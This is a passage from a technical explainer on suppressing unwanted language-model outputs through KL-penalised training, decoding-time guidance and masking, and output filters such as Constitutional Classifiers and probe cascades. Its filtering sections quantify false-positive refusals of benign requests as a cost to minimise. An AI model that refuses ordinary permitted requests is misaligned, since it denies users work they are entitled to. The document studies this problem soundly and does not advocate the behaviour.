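Stopping early limits the total change but doesn't correct this bias. In practice, it may still achieve much of what an explicit penalty does. *Conditioning Predictive Models* reports that explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping at a chosen divergence. In one experiment it cites, training with a penalty produced higher measured reward than early stopping at the same divergence, but no higher true reward.

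### Why variety disappears

Dymetman argues that in practice a small b can move the model away from the conditioned distribution, though in theory it should bring the model close to it. A real network can't match that distribution exactly, so training can only produce an approximation. In his example, the conditioned distribution produces three acceptable outputs 20, 44 and 36 per cent of the time. One candidate model succeeds 93 per cent of the time and keeps these proportions. Another succeeds 98 per cent of the time but gives the third output 88 per cent of the time. For any b below about 0.064, the second candidate scores higher on the objective, because its five extra percentage points of success outweigh its larger divergence.

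The direction of the penalty also matters, because KL(q‖p) increases only slightly when a model loses good answers. *ARMOR* (2026) tracked both directions during training with a standard penalty. Models converged on a narrow set of shortcuts that the reference model already used, which kept the penalty small, while KL(p‖q) grew much larger and performance fell.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to maximising average reward, which the KL penalty counteracts but doesn't remove. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, so that training makes probabilities proportional to rewards. This prevents collapse, but it doesn't preserve the base model's behaviour either. With a pass/fail reward and no KL penalty, all acceptable outcomes would become equally likely, however rare they had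 been before.

*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tested six values of b from 0.001 to 0.3 on a small model and compared the penalty with replay, which keeps training the model on correct solutions it found earlier. On the PantryPlan task, the model trained with the strongest penalty had a diversity score of 0.93, compared with 0.91 before training and 0.56 with replay. It solved 83 per cent of problems within eight attempts, slightly more than with replay. On the MathIR task, the same setting also kept more diversity than replay, but the model solved only 21 per cent of problems, compared with 82 per cent with replay.

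A possible reason is that a strong penalty limits how much training can raise the success rate. By the formula for the optimum, with b = 0.3, a pass/fail reward can multiply the odds of success by at most 28, so a base success rate of one in a thousand can't rise above 3 per cent. A strong penalty therefore suits tasks that the base model already does fairly well, which are also the tasks where preserving its behaviour makes most sense.

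### Putting the penalty on benign prompts

The ordinary penalty misses soup recipes if they aren't in the training set, so an obvious fix is to compute a penalty on them too. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tried this while training Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, to predict how its answers would change if the prompt were different. The training labels came from the original model, so they would become wrong if training changed the model's ordinary behaviour. On 1 per cent of the training samples, the researchers added a penalty computed on general conversations from WildChat, a collection of chatbot logs. It compared the original and trained models' probabilities for every possible next token. The model's behaviour on ordinary prompts stayed essentially unchanged.

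This is encouraging, especially as the penalty applied to so few samples. But the experiment was preliminary, used supervised training, and involved two kinds of prompt that were unusually easy to tell apart. Questions about how an answer would change look different from ordinary chat, so a network can learn to behave differently on one without disturbing the other. This would probably be harder with angry and polite parcel complaints, which are much more alike.

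The KL penalty need not use much extra memory. Many developers keep the original weights fixed and train only a small add-on called an adapter. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) notes that running the model with its adapter switched off gives the base model's probabilities without loading a second copy.

If the base model sometimes insults people on the protected prompts, however, a penalty on the whole distribution preserves the insults too. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids this by penalising only changes in the relative probabilities of correct replies. Before training, the base model answers a separate set of prompts, and a verifier keeps the correct answers. During training, the penalty compares the base and current models as if each could give only correct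 replies. One part of the penalty raises the probability of the stored correct answers. The other subtracts the general push towards correctness that the first part would otherwise create, which leaves the total success rate to the reward.

In theory, the new penalty resolves a conflict in the standard method. An ordinary penalty always leaves some failures at the optimum because it restrains changes to the success rate as well as to the proportions among correct replies. With the new penalty, the optimum is the conditioned distribution itself. In tests on models of several sizes that learned new tasks in succession, the method balanced learning and retention better than existing penalties. It doesn't penalize changes among incorrect replies, so a model that still fails occasionally could move from rudeness to threats. It also drops any prompt that the base model never answered correctly.

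### Self-distillation compared with GRPO

Wang and colleagues compared GRPO with self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO). At each token of the model's reply, SDPO moves the next-token probabilities of the model (the student) towards those of a copy that has seen a correct solution (the teacher). Each token therefore has its own training target, whereas GRPO gives the whole reply a single score.

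Their theorem concerns where those targets lead. Take the distribution that results from copying the teacher exactly, and compare it with the smallest change that reaches the same success rate. The excess divergence equals

E[ Σ KL( teacher's next-token probabilities ‖ ideal next-token probabilities ) ]

where the sum runs over the tokens of a reply, and the average is over replies written with the teacher's probabilities. The proof takes two steps. The ideal distribution differs from the base model only by one factor for successful replies and another for failures. Because both distributions succeed equally often, these factors cancel on average, and the excess is simply the divergence between the teacher's distribution and the ideal one. A standard rule then splits that divergence into a sum over tokens.

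The excess is zero only if the teacher matches the ideal at every token, which is unlikely when the teacher is given one particular solution. Suppose the base model always solves a problem correctly, using algebra 60 per cent of the time and geometry 40 per cent. A teacher that is given the algebraic solution might use algebra 95 per cent of the time. Training the model to match the teacher increases its KL divergence from the base model by 0.33 nats without making its answers more correct.

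The comparison between the two methods depends on the tests, because the theorem doesn't show that GRPO does better. The same argument gives excess divergence for any method that misses the ideal. The proof also assumes, based on earlier experiments, that excess divergence causes forgetting.

In the main test, Wang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics, science, tool use and coding, in that order. After each stage, they measured its accuracy on ten benchmarks, including tests of logic and general knowledge not used in training. They ran SDPO with a frozen teacher and with one that moved 5 per cent of the way towards the student at each step. In a third version, the teacher was frozen and the student also learned to copy the teacher's reasoning before the final answer.

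| Average accuracy, per cent | GRPO | SDPO, frozen teacher | SDPO, frozen teacher, with reasoning | SDPO, moving teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.6 | 61.6 | 61.6 | 61.6 |
| After mathematics | 64.5 | 64.3 | 61.0 | 60.6 |
| After science | 66.9 | 67.0 | 58.8 | 55.3 |
| After tool use | 69.1 | 59.0 | 52.5 | 0.1 |
| After coding | 69.9 | 52.6 | 42.8 | 0.0 |

SDPO with a frozen teacher learned faster than GRPO at first. On AIME, a mathematics competition, it raised accuracy from 33 to 56 per cent in the first stage, while GRPO reached 45. By the end of training, SDPO had fallen to 34 per cent and GRPO had risen to 57. SDPO lost the most in tool use, where its accuracy on the main benchmark fell from 49 per cent before any training to 10 per cent at the end. Part of that loss came during the tool-use stage itself, when accuracy dropped from 48 to 37 per cent, so the model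 was both forgetting old tasks and failing to learn the new one. SDPO finished ahead of GRPO in science, with 71 per cent against 62.

The moving teacher caused the model to collapse into endlessly repeating the formatting command for a final answer. Earlier stages had required that command, but the tool-use stage used a different format. The student produced the command, the teacher learned it from the student, and the next update made it even more likely. Training on coding third, instead of tool use, avoided the collapse, but the model still lost nearly all its ability to use tools.

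GRPO also outperformed SDPO on two other models. On a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, average accuracy rose from 46 to 60 per cent with GRPO and ended at 46 with SDPO. On a Qwen3 model without separate reasoning, it rose from 52 to 72 per cent over three stages with GRPO and fell to 12 with SDPO. Some of the Qwen3 gain may reflect formatting rather than knowledge, because the model started at 15 per cent on GPQA, a four-option science test where guessing would score 25.

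GRPO ran with a KL coefficient of zero, so an explicit penalty can't explain its better retention. SDPO used a learning rate ten times higher than GRPO's and four times as many questions per step, and either difference could make a model drift further. SDPO's success rate also rose more, so part of its larger change after the mathematics stage may have been necessary for that gain.

In a follow-up experiment, Wang and colleagues took the model SDPO had trained on mathematics, kept only the strongest components of the change to each weight matrix, and halved them. Accuracy on AIME fell from 56 to 50 per cent, still above GRPO's 45. On logic puzzles, SDPO had cut accuracy from 82 to 75 per cent, and halving the components raised it to 79, close to GRPO's 81.

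## Guidance during generation

Guidance adjusts the probability of each token during generation without changing the model's weights, so it avoids the risk that training will alter responses to unrelated prompts. Exact guidance produces the conditioned distribution and leaves responses to benign inputs unchanged. However, it depends on one quantity that usually takes too much computation to calculate, and practical methods differ mainly in how they approximate it.

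### Exact guidance

Let u be the prompt plus the text so far, and let V(u) be the probability that the base model, continuing from u, ends with an acceptable reply. Exact guidance multiplies the probability of each possible next token x by V(ux), the same quantity once x has joined the text, and then rescales:

q(x|u) = p(x|u) · V(ux) / V(u)

Dividing by V(u) makes the probabilities add up to one, because V(u) is the average of V(ux) over all next tokens x, weighted by their probabilities. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* gives this formula for outputs that must obey a grammar.

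Multiplying the formula over all the tokens of a reply y gives the probability of the whole reply. Each intermediate V appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so they cancel. This leaves p(y) times V of the finished reply (1 if it is acceptable, 0 if not), divided by V of the prompt, which is the base success rate z. An acceptable reply therefore gets probability p(y)/z, the same as in the conditioned distribution.

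Suppose the base model opens its reply to the parcel complaint with "Sorry" 60 per cent of the time and "Look" 40 per cent. Replies that open with "Sorry" are always polite, but half of those that open with "Look" turn into insults, so z is 0.8. Exact guidance raises the probability of "Sorry" to 0.6 × 1/0.8, or 75 per cent, and lowers that of "Look" to 0.4 × 0.5/0.8, or 25 per cent. Guidance has to act on the first word, before anything rude appears, which is why V works as a look-ahead term.

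If all next tokens are equally likely to lead to an acceptable ending, every V(ux) equals V(u) and the formula changes nothing. This holds at every token on a benign input where every reply passes, and at many points when only some replies pass. For example, choosing "parcel" over "package" probably doesn't affect whether an insult follows, so exact guidance leaves that choice alone.

V is hard to compute because it sums over every possible continuation. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) computes it exactly for some simple grammars, such as balanced brackets. Parys and colleagues point out that knowing the grammar isn't enough in general, because the sum also depends on the model's probabilities for all the continuations, which a language model supplies only one token at a time.

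### Token masking

The most common approximation replaces V with 1 if at least one acceptable output starts this way, and with 0 if none does. A program deletes the forbidden tokens and rescales the probabilities of the rest, as in the earlier ban on the word "bad". Developers use this method, called masking, to make models produce valid database queries, computer code or JSON, a format for passing data between programs. If the base model would never have written a forbidden token, masking changes nothing, so it passes the test on benign inputs. On mixed inputs, it distorts the proportions among acceptable outputs.

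Dang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, give a small example. A model writes three digits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and an output is acceptable if it contains exactly one 1. Three strings qualify:

| String | Conditioned distribution | Token masking |
|---|---|---|
| 001 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 010 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 100 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

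Both digits can still lead to a valid string at the first step, so masking leaves them equally likely. Half the outputs are then 100, the only valid string that starts with 1. Exact guidance weights each digit by the fraction of its possible endings that are valid, which is half for 0 and a quarter for 1. It therefore starts with 0 two-thirds of the time, which gives each valid string the correct probability of one third.

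The necessary change here is ln(8/3), or 0.98 nats, and masking adds 0.06 nats of collateral change. The collateral change can be much larger. In an example from *The Parser Already Knows* (2026), the acceptable outputs are 00000 and the sixteen five-digit binary strings that start with 1. Masking gives 00000 a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/17, so the collateral change is 0.75 nats, more than the necessary 0.63.

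*AdapTrack* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows the same effect in a coding model. A programmer using version 2.0 of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, needs a function that finds the rank of a matrix. The model gives 57 per cent probability to `matrix_rank`, which this version no longer accepts, 19 per cent to the correct `linalg.matrix_rank`, and only 0.2 per cent to `matrix_power`, which does something else. Masking lets the model write `matrix_`, because a valid name starts that way, and only then forbids `rank`. As a result, `matrix_power` ends up with 58 per cent and `linalg.matrix_rank` with 20 per cent. Conditioning would have kept the correct name 96 times as likely as `matrix_power`.

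Masking can also lead to dead ends. Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*, describe a rule that no word may exceed five letters. A model can write "30-yr fixed mortg" without breaking the rule, but then it has no sensible way to continue.

### How the distortion adds up

If the permitted tokens at one step have total probability α, masking divides the probability of each by α, which adds ln(1/α) nats of divergence. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, show that the total divergence is the sum of these terms over all steps, averaged over the masked outputs. They call it a "projection tax". If the permitted tokens hold 1 per cent of the probability, one step adds 4.6 nats, and ten such steps add 46.

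However, some of this tax is necessary change. Masking gives a valid output its original probability divided by the product of the α's along its path, so the ratio between two outputs changes only if their products differ. The product is 1/2 for 001 and 010 but 1/4 for 100, so 100 becomes twice as likely as either of the others. When every valid output passes through the same unlikely tokens, the products are equal and masking gives the exact conditioned distribution, however large the tax.

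Reddy and colleagues isolated the effect of masking by testing six models, with between 1 and 14 billion parameters, on problems from the maths benchmark MATH500. Asking for the answer in a fixed JSON format lowered accuracy by at most 5 percentage points. Enforcing the format by masking lowered it by a further 9 to 28 points. The largest model's accuracy fell from 76 per cent to 71 per cent when the format was requested, and to 48 per cent when it was enforced.

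Reddy and colleagues attribute the loss to repeated rescaling when the permitted tokens have little probability. But in their simplest example, the format is a fixed opening followed by a single answer token. Every answer shares that opening, so masking leaves the proportions among answers unchanged. In such cases, the loss more likely occurs because the format leaves the model no room to reason before answering. The conditioned distribution is then a poor target, because it contains the answers the model gives without reasoning.

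Their remedy addresses both problems by having the model write a free draft first, then produce the formatted answer under the mask with the draft in view. The draft contains the working and makes the required format more probable. Average accuracy over the six models and four benchmarks rose from 33 to 44 per cent. On MATH500, the largest model's accuracy rose from 48 to 59 per cent, still well short of the 76 per cent it reached with no required format.

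### Correcting the mask

Several methods restore the proportions that masking distorts, mostly by learning about V through trial and error.

Masking may require a program to check more than 100,000 tokens at every step. Lipkin and colleagues first reduce this work with adaptive rejection sampling, which draws one token and checks only that one. If the token fails, the method removes it and draws again. The results have the same distribution as masking, including its distortion, but in a pattern-matching test the method took about a fiftieth of the time.

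To remove the distortion, the system gives each partial output a weight equal to the product of its α's, which reverses the division that masking performed. In the three-string example, weights of 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4 turn masking's probabilities into three equal values of 1/8. Because rejection sampling checks only a few tokens, it must estimate α. After finding a permitted token, it keeps drawing until it finds another. If the first round removed tokens with total probability r, and both rounds together removed n tokens, the estimate is (1 − r)/(n + 1), which is correct on average. The system writes several outputs in parallel and, along the way, tends to copy those with high weights and drop those with low ones. This procedure, sequential Monte Carlo, approaches the conditioned distribution as the number of parallel outputs grows.

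Dang and colleagues reduce the number needed by looking further ahead. Their simpler method also forbids tokens after which no valid ending would fit within the length limit. It made every output valid in a test where ordinary masking left about 5 per cent of JSON outputs invalid, and it ran only 10 per cent slower than unguided generation.

Their second method trains a hidden Markov model, a far simpler statistical model, to imitate the language model. For this simple model, the chance of a valid ending is easy to compute. The method then combines the two models' probabilities for each token:

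p(x|u)^w · h(x|u, valid)^(1−w)

Here h is the simple model and w is a number between 0 and 1. Unlike exact guidance, this formula would pull the language model's word choices towards those of h even if every continuation were valid. Sequential Monte Carlo can correct this, but only with enough parallel outputs. In a test on turning questions into database queries, accuracy with a single output was 56 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for plain masking. With eight outputs it was 69 per cent, compared with 67 per cent for masking with the same correction.

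Constrained adaptive rejection sampling, the method of Parys and colleagues, gives exact results without estimating weights. It works as follows:

1. The model writes a whole output without a mask.
2. At each position along the way, a grammar checker lists all the forbidden next tokens, including those the model didn't choose.
3. The system records these dead ends in a tree and subtracts their probability from the branches that lead to them.
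4. If the output is valid, the system returns it. Otherwise the model starts again, with the dead ends gone.

Outputs that the system hasn't ruled out keep their original proportions, so every output it returns comes from the conditioned distribution. It improves on plain resampling by ruling out every forbidden token along the path of a failed output. In an example with a grammar for simple sums, the model writes "0++", which is invalid. Ruling out only outputs that start this way removes 9 per cent of the total probability, while ruling out every forbidden token along the path removes 63 per cent. The method struggles when errors show up late, because each failure then rules out very little, as when a rule concerns only the twentieth token. On one task, writing test scripts for a database, it failed to collect 100 valid outputs in 2,000 attempts.

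Markov chain methods start from a masked output and revise it. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* cuts the output at a random point, rewrites the rest under the mask, and then decides whether to keep the new version. The probability of keeping it is

min( 1, p(new) · m(old|new) / ( p(old) · m(new|old) ) )

where m is the probability that the masked rewriting turns one version into the other. This formula accepts changes more readily when they lead away from outputs that masking favours. If each rewrite starts from scratch in the three-string example, the chain always accepts a move from 100 to 001 but accepts the reverse move only half the time. The probability of 100 falls from 1/2 to 3/8 after one step and to 11/32 after two, on its way to 1/3.

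After ten steps, the measured divergence was 2.1 to 5.1 times lower than with masking, depending on how the method chose where to cut. The researchers also used the outputs to search for bugs in SQLite, a database program. The best version exercised 34 per cent of the program's branches, compared with 28 per cent for masking. Of the three versions, it was the furthest from the conditioned distribution, though the differences were small. A closer match therefore didn't always produce more useful outputs.

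Li and colleagues' method lets the model go back and change a word. When the mask forbids `rank` after `matrix_`, the method recalculates the probability of `matrix` as 0.55 per cent instead of 60. It keeps `matrix` with a probability of 0.55/60, or about 0.9 per cent, and otherwise returns to that point and picks another word. It treats unexplored continuations as fully valid, so the probabilities are correct only relative to the invalid continuations found so far.

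The table gives accuracy figures from Lipkin and colleagues, Parys and colleagues, and Li and colleagues. Parys and colleagues also tested the Markov chain method. Only the second and third rows come from the same experiment.

| Correction | Task | Masking, per cent | Corrected, per cent | Cost compared with masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential Monte Carlo, five outputs | Database queries | 56.9 | 60.8 | 5 times the running time |
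| Constrained adaptive rejection sampling | Database queries | 52.5 | 57.8 | 1.1 times the outputs |
| Markov chain, ten steps | Database queries | 52.5 | 56.9 | 10 times the outputs |
| Backtracking | Renamed functions | 18.4 | 54.9 | 1.6 times the model calls |

The exact method was the most accurate correction in its experiment and used the least computation, but the base model already wrote valid queries about half the time. Li and colleagues measured the large gain from backtracking on a test they built to expose the problem. Backtracking raised accuracy from 36 to 49 per cent on GitHub code that used the same functions, and from 64 to 69 per cent on a general programming benchmark.

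A developer can also shift the extra computation from generation to training. *GrammarRL* (2026) trains a model to write well under a mask, using a frozen reference model to score its outputs. This raised accuracy by an average of 9.8 points over masking alone. On two of three tasks, the trained model matched or beat sampling corrections that generate ten times as much text. But training changes the weights, so it again risks changing the model's outputs on unrelated prompts.

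### Estimating the look-ahead with a classifier

A mask that bans slurs still allows insults made of ordinary words. For targets such as politeness, a second model has to estimate V from the unfinished text. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes several such methods. One trains a classifier to predict whether a partial text will end up with the desired attribute. Another, DExperts, subtracts the logits of an "anti-expert" model from those of an "expert" model and adds the difference to the base model's logits. To reduce toxicity, the expert could be trained on polite text and the anti-expert on toxic text.

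A classifier's errors, however large, do harm only when they differ between tokens. If a classifier gives every continuation of a soup recipe a 0.7 chance of being polite, rescaling removes the common factor and the recipe stays the same. But if it scores "chop the onions" slightly below "slice the onions", it will change how often each appears, though neither is rude.

Such errors can also compound. The true V at any point equals the average of its values one token later, which is why the middle terms cancelled. If the estimates also had this property, only the score of the finished reply would matter, but a separately trained classifier may not have it. If the mismatch favours one polite reply over another by 1 per cent at each of 200 tokens, the ratio of their probabilities changes by a factor of 1.01²⁰⁰, or more than sevenfold.

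### Fixed biases on tokens

An and colleagues propose a method that needs no second model. They count how often each token appears in text with and without the target style, and turn the counts into a score for each token. At each step, the method picks the few highest-scoring tokens from among the base model's most likely ones and adds a constant to their logits.

This method does not look ahead. It also never switches off, because some candidates score highest at every step, and it raises their logits by a constant even when the text already has the right style. In a test on reading level, the best constant was 1.5, which multiplies the odds of the favoured tokens by about 4.5. If those tokens originally held half the probability, they now hold 82 per cent. That is a divergence of 0.22 nats at a single token, the same divergence needed to remove every insult from the poem example.

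The method steers strongly. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the share of texts that a judge placed at the intended reading level rose from 37 per cent with prompting alone to 85 per cent. On politeness, the share rose from 57 to 77 per cent. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, improved from 12.0 to 8.9 on reading level but worsened from 18.6 to 25.9 on politeness. Neither the judge's ratings nor perplexity shows how much the method changes text that was already polite.

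### Turning up the guidance scale

Many methods include a setting, the guidance scale, that makes the steering stronger. Let A(y) be the probability that a reply y has the desired attribute. Guidance with scale s aims for

q(y) ∝ p(y) · A(y)^s

Guidance with a scale of 1 is ordinary conditioning on the attribute. Larger scales exaggerate the differences between replies, including acceptable ones. For example, a developer might accept any reply that scores above 0.5, and two replies might score 0.9 and 0.6. A scale of 1 multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. A scale of 3 multiplies it by 1.5³, or about 3.4. If these were the only two replies and were equally likely at first, the higher-scoring one would then appear 77 per cent of the time. The KL divergence from the original distribution would be 0.16 nats, all of it collateral change because both replies were already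 acceptable.

The formula matches the optimum of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty when the reward is ln A(y) and the penalty coefficient b is 1/s. Raising the scale s therefore affects acceptable outputs in the same way as weakening the penalty. If every finished reply scores either 0 or 1, raising the scores to a power doesn't change them, so the acceptable replies keep their relative proportions.

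That safeguard disappears when a method applies the power at each token, because the V's no longer cancel. In the three-string example, V is 1/2 after a first 0 and 1/4 after a first 1. Cubing these values makes 0 eight times as likely as 1, rather than twice, so 100 gets a probability of 1/9. Only a scale of 1 gives it the correct 1/3. Masking, which gave 100 a probability of 1/2, corresponds to a scale of 0, since any positive V to the power of 0 is 1.

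Classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans introduced for image generators, gets the same effect without a classifier. The system runs the model with and without a description of the desired attribute, then exaggerates the difference between the two predictions. In a language model, it adds s times the difference in log-probabilities to the log-probabilities without the description. If the description doesn't change the next-token probabilities, the guidance has no effect at any value of s, but a high s amplifies small differences. Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, commonly uses 7.5. In a language model, that scale would change the ratio of two tokens' probabilities by a factor of 21 if their attribute scores were 0.9 and 0.6.

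### Selective guidance in image models

A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing it over several dozen steps. To avoid an unwanted concept such as violence, a system can run classifier-free guidance in reverse, pushing each step away from that concept. If the strength of the push is constant, it applies even to pictures that would not have contained violence, such as a landscape.

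The ideal strength for steering away from a concept follows from the same reasoning as exact guidance. Let P be the probability that the finished picture will show the concept, given the half-finished one. Conditioning on the concept's absence means following the gradient of ln(1 − P), which equals −P/(1 − P) times the gradient of ln P. Classifier-free guidance already computes the gradient of ln P, so the strength should equal P/(1 − P), the odds that the concept will appear. When P is 0.9 the strength is 9, and when P is 0.001 it is about 0.001, which leaves the picture practically unchanged.

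*Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* (Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues, 2024) estimates these odds as the image forms. When the researchers removed one class from models trained on small images, their method preserved image quality and the balance among the remaining classes better than the other methods they tested. Preserving that balance is like keeping acceptable replies in the same proportions to one another.

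*Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2023) uses a threshold instead. It compares the model's prediction for the user's prompt with its prediction for a list of unwanted concepts, and applies guidance only in the parts of the picture where the comparison crosses the threshold. It can also withhold guidance during the first few steps, which set the overall composition. On prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures, the strongest setting reduced their share from 39 to 9 per cent. The researchers reported no adverse effect on image quality or on how well pictures matched ordinary captions.

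Those are average scores, which can stay the same even if every picture changes. Diffusion models allow a stricter check, because a run that starts from the same noise with the same settings can reproduce the same picture. If the guidance stays at zero throughout, the guided and unguided pictures should be identical, so a developer can count the unrelated pictures that changed at all.

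## Filtering, resampling and rewriting finished outputs

A filter evaluates a complete draft, which is easier than evaluating a reply while most of it is unwritten, as guidance must. It doesn't change the model's weights or token probabilities. If the classifier's score is below a threshold, the system sends the draft unchanged. Otherwise the filter flags the draft, and the system may block it, sample another, pass the request to another model or rewrite the text.

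On a benign input, therefore, only false positives cause collateral change. How much changes depends on how often they occur and on what the user receives instead of the original output.

### What replaces a flagged draft

Let f(y) be the probability that the classifier flags reply y. If the system draws again after every flag, the earlier argument for rejection sampling still works, with p(y) · (1 − f(y)) in place of p(y):

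q(y) = p(y) · (1 − f(y)) / Z

Here Z, the sum of p(y) · (1 − f(y)) over all replies, is the probability that a draft passes. A perfect classifier has f = 0 for acceptable replies and f = 1 for the rest, so Z equals the base success rate z and q is the conditioned distribution.

Most real classifiers give the same text the same score every time, so a false positive removes a reply altogether. Suppose every reply to a request for a soup recipe is acceptable, but the classifier flags replies that together have a probability of 0.5 per cent. Resampling then divides the probability of each remaining reply by 0.995. The resulting divergence of 0.005 nats is entirely collateral.

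Unlike resampling, blocking keeps the probability of every passing reply exactly the same, but it moves the blocked 0.5 per cent to a stock refusal. If the base model would have given that refusal once in a million times, the divergence is 0.005 · ln 5,000, or about 0.043 nats, more than eight times as much as with resampling.

The results of the other two actions depend on the quality of the substitute. A second model's soup recipe is probably one the base model might have written, so the divergence stays small even if the recipe is slightly worse. A rewriter can also keep the divergence small. In the parcel example, always turning "Stop whining" into the apology gives a divergence of 0.108 nats, barely above the necessary 0.105.

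### The price of drawing again

Resampling takes 1/Z drafts on average, or 1/z with a perfect classifier, which is 1.11 for the parcel complaint, 1.25 for the poem and 100 for a prompt on which the base model succeeds 1 per cent of the time. A few hard prompts can account for most of the drafts. If 99 prompts in 100 always pass and the other passes once in a thousand tries, the average is about 11 drafts per prompt. A developer can cap the number of drafts and return a refusal if none passes. With a cap of three, one parcel complaint in a thousand would end in a refusal.

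When a program can check a rule on unfinished text, the system can also use failed drafts to avoid later failures. In tests on database scripts, Parys and colleagues found that ruling out only the failed drafts left the rejection rate above 99 per cent after 1,000 samples. Their method, which also rules out the other tokens forbidden at each point in those drafts, reduced it to between 70 and 95 per cent after 100. They prove that the expected gain never increases from one sample to the next, so a system can stop updating its records once the gains become small. The method would help much less with a toxicity classifier, which doesn't supply a list of forbidden next tokens.

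A more serious problem is that the classifier may miss a bad draft each time the system resamples. Suppose the base model replies acceptably to a request only 1 per cent of the time, and the filter catches 95 per cent of bad drafts and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of good ones. About 5 per cent of all drafts are then bad but pass the filter, and about 1 per cent are good and pass. A system that refuses at the first flag therefore returns a bad reply 5 per cent of the time, while one that resamples until a draft passes does so 83 per cent of the time. Resampling suits prompts that the base model usually handles well, and blocking is safer for the others.

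*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022) estimated this failure rate for classifiers used to reject and redraw text continuations that described an injury. With the final classifier, about 2.2 per 100,000 accepted continuations were still failures. The estimate would be too low if the classifier missed more injuries on the prompts most likely to produce them. The test data also contained very few misses, so a few unseen ones could have raised the figure substantially.

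### Small error rates on a large volume

Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. A filter that catches 95 per cent of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the benign ones stops 950 harmful requests and 4,995 benign ones, so 84 per cent of its flags are mistakes.

An ordinary user, such as someone writing soup recipes, still gets a false positive only once in 200 requests, and that is the relevant figure for them. The 84 per cent figure matters to anyone who reads the flags or might suspend accounts because of them. Reducing the false-positive rate to 0.05 per cent would cut the number of benign requests stopped to about 500, and most flags would then be correct.

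A filter's threshold can be right even when a high share of its flags are mistaken. If a developer considers a missed harmful reply 1,000 times as bad as a needless block, blocking is worthwhile whenever the chance of harm exceeds about one in 1,000, even if nearly every flag turns out to be false. The ratio is far lower for an occasional rude reply about a parcel, so the filter should block only at a much higher probability of rudeness.

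### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published refusal rates for several generations of filter. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system meant to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One classifier reads the user's request, and another reads the reply as the model writes it. The researchers trained both on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. Permitted entries, such as explaining high-school chemistry, help limit false positives.

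The prototype, which the researchers had tuned for robustness, would have refused about 44 per cent of Claude.ai traffic. They then expanded the list of permitted content, recalibrated the thresholds and varied the training data more, which reduced refusals to 1.74 per cent. A version aimed only at chemical weapons raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and required 23.7 per cent more computing. It helped to block 95 per cent of attempts to trick the model, compared with 14 per cent with the model's own training alone.

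To set the thresholds, Sharma and colleagues looked for the pair that caught the most attacks without raising the false-positive rate on multi-turn WildChat conversations by more than 0.5 percentage points. They found that the increase in false positives was more noticeable for questions about chemistry, a difference that an average over ordinary chat can hide.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first replaced the system's two classifiers with one that reads the reply together with the request. They then added a smaller classifier that screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the larger classifier. Finally, they replaced the smaller classifier with a probe, a linear formula applied to activations that Claude has already computed. They estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about a twenty-thousandth of the computation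 of a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

| System | Refusals on production traffic, per cent | Added computing cost, relative to the older design | Serious failures found per 100,000 attack attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and reply classifiers | 0.073 | 100 | 1.9 |
| One classifier for both | 0.038 | 150 | 0.9 |
| Small classifier, then large | 0.036 | 27.8 | 0.9 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 0.050 | 3.5 | 0.5 |

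The researchers tested the last system in a month-long shadow run on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, scoring requests without acting on them. The probe escalated 5.5 per cent of traffic. The final decision used a weighted average of the two scores and flagged 0.05 per cent of traffic, so the second stage cleared about 99 of every 100 escalated exchanges. A false alarm from the probe alone uses a little computing time but leaves the reply unchanged, so the probe can be far more sensitive than a filter that blocks on its own.

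Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05 per cent with the 0.38 per cent that Sharma and colleagues reported. However, their own version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073 per cent, so most of the improvement probably comes from different thresholds, training or traffic. The final system also refused slightly more than the cascade without a probe, but it used less compute and was more robust. The probe flagged more benign scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, even though the researchers had set all of them to the same refusal rate on WildChat.

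All these refusal rates include correctly flagged requests, so they are upper limits on false positives. A rate of 0.05 per cent means that at most 500 requests in a million are false positives, however rare real attacks are.

Other laboratories use similar cascades. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI's begins with a fast classifier that checks only whether the content concerns a high-risk topic such as biology. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a cascade for Google's models in which a probe decides alone when its score is above an upper threshold or below a lower one. A language model that uses more compute decides the cases in between. Moving the thresholds further apart increases compute but leaves fewer decisions to the probe. The paper also tests for false positives on random long conversations excluded from both training and validation, which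 guards against tuning the filter to the test data.

### Handing the request to another model

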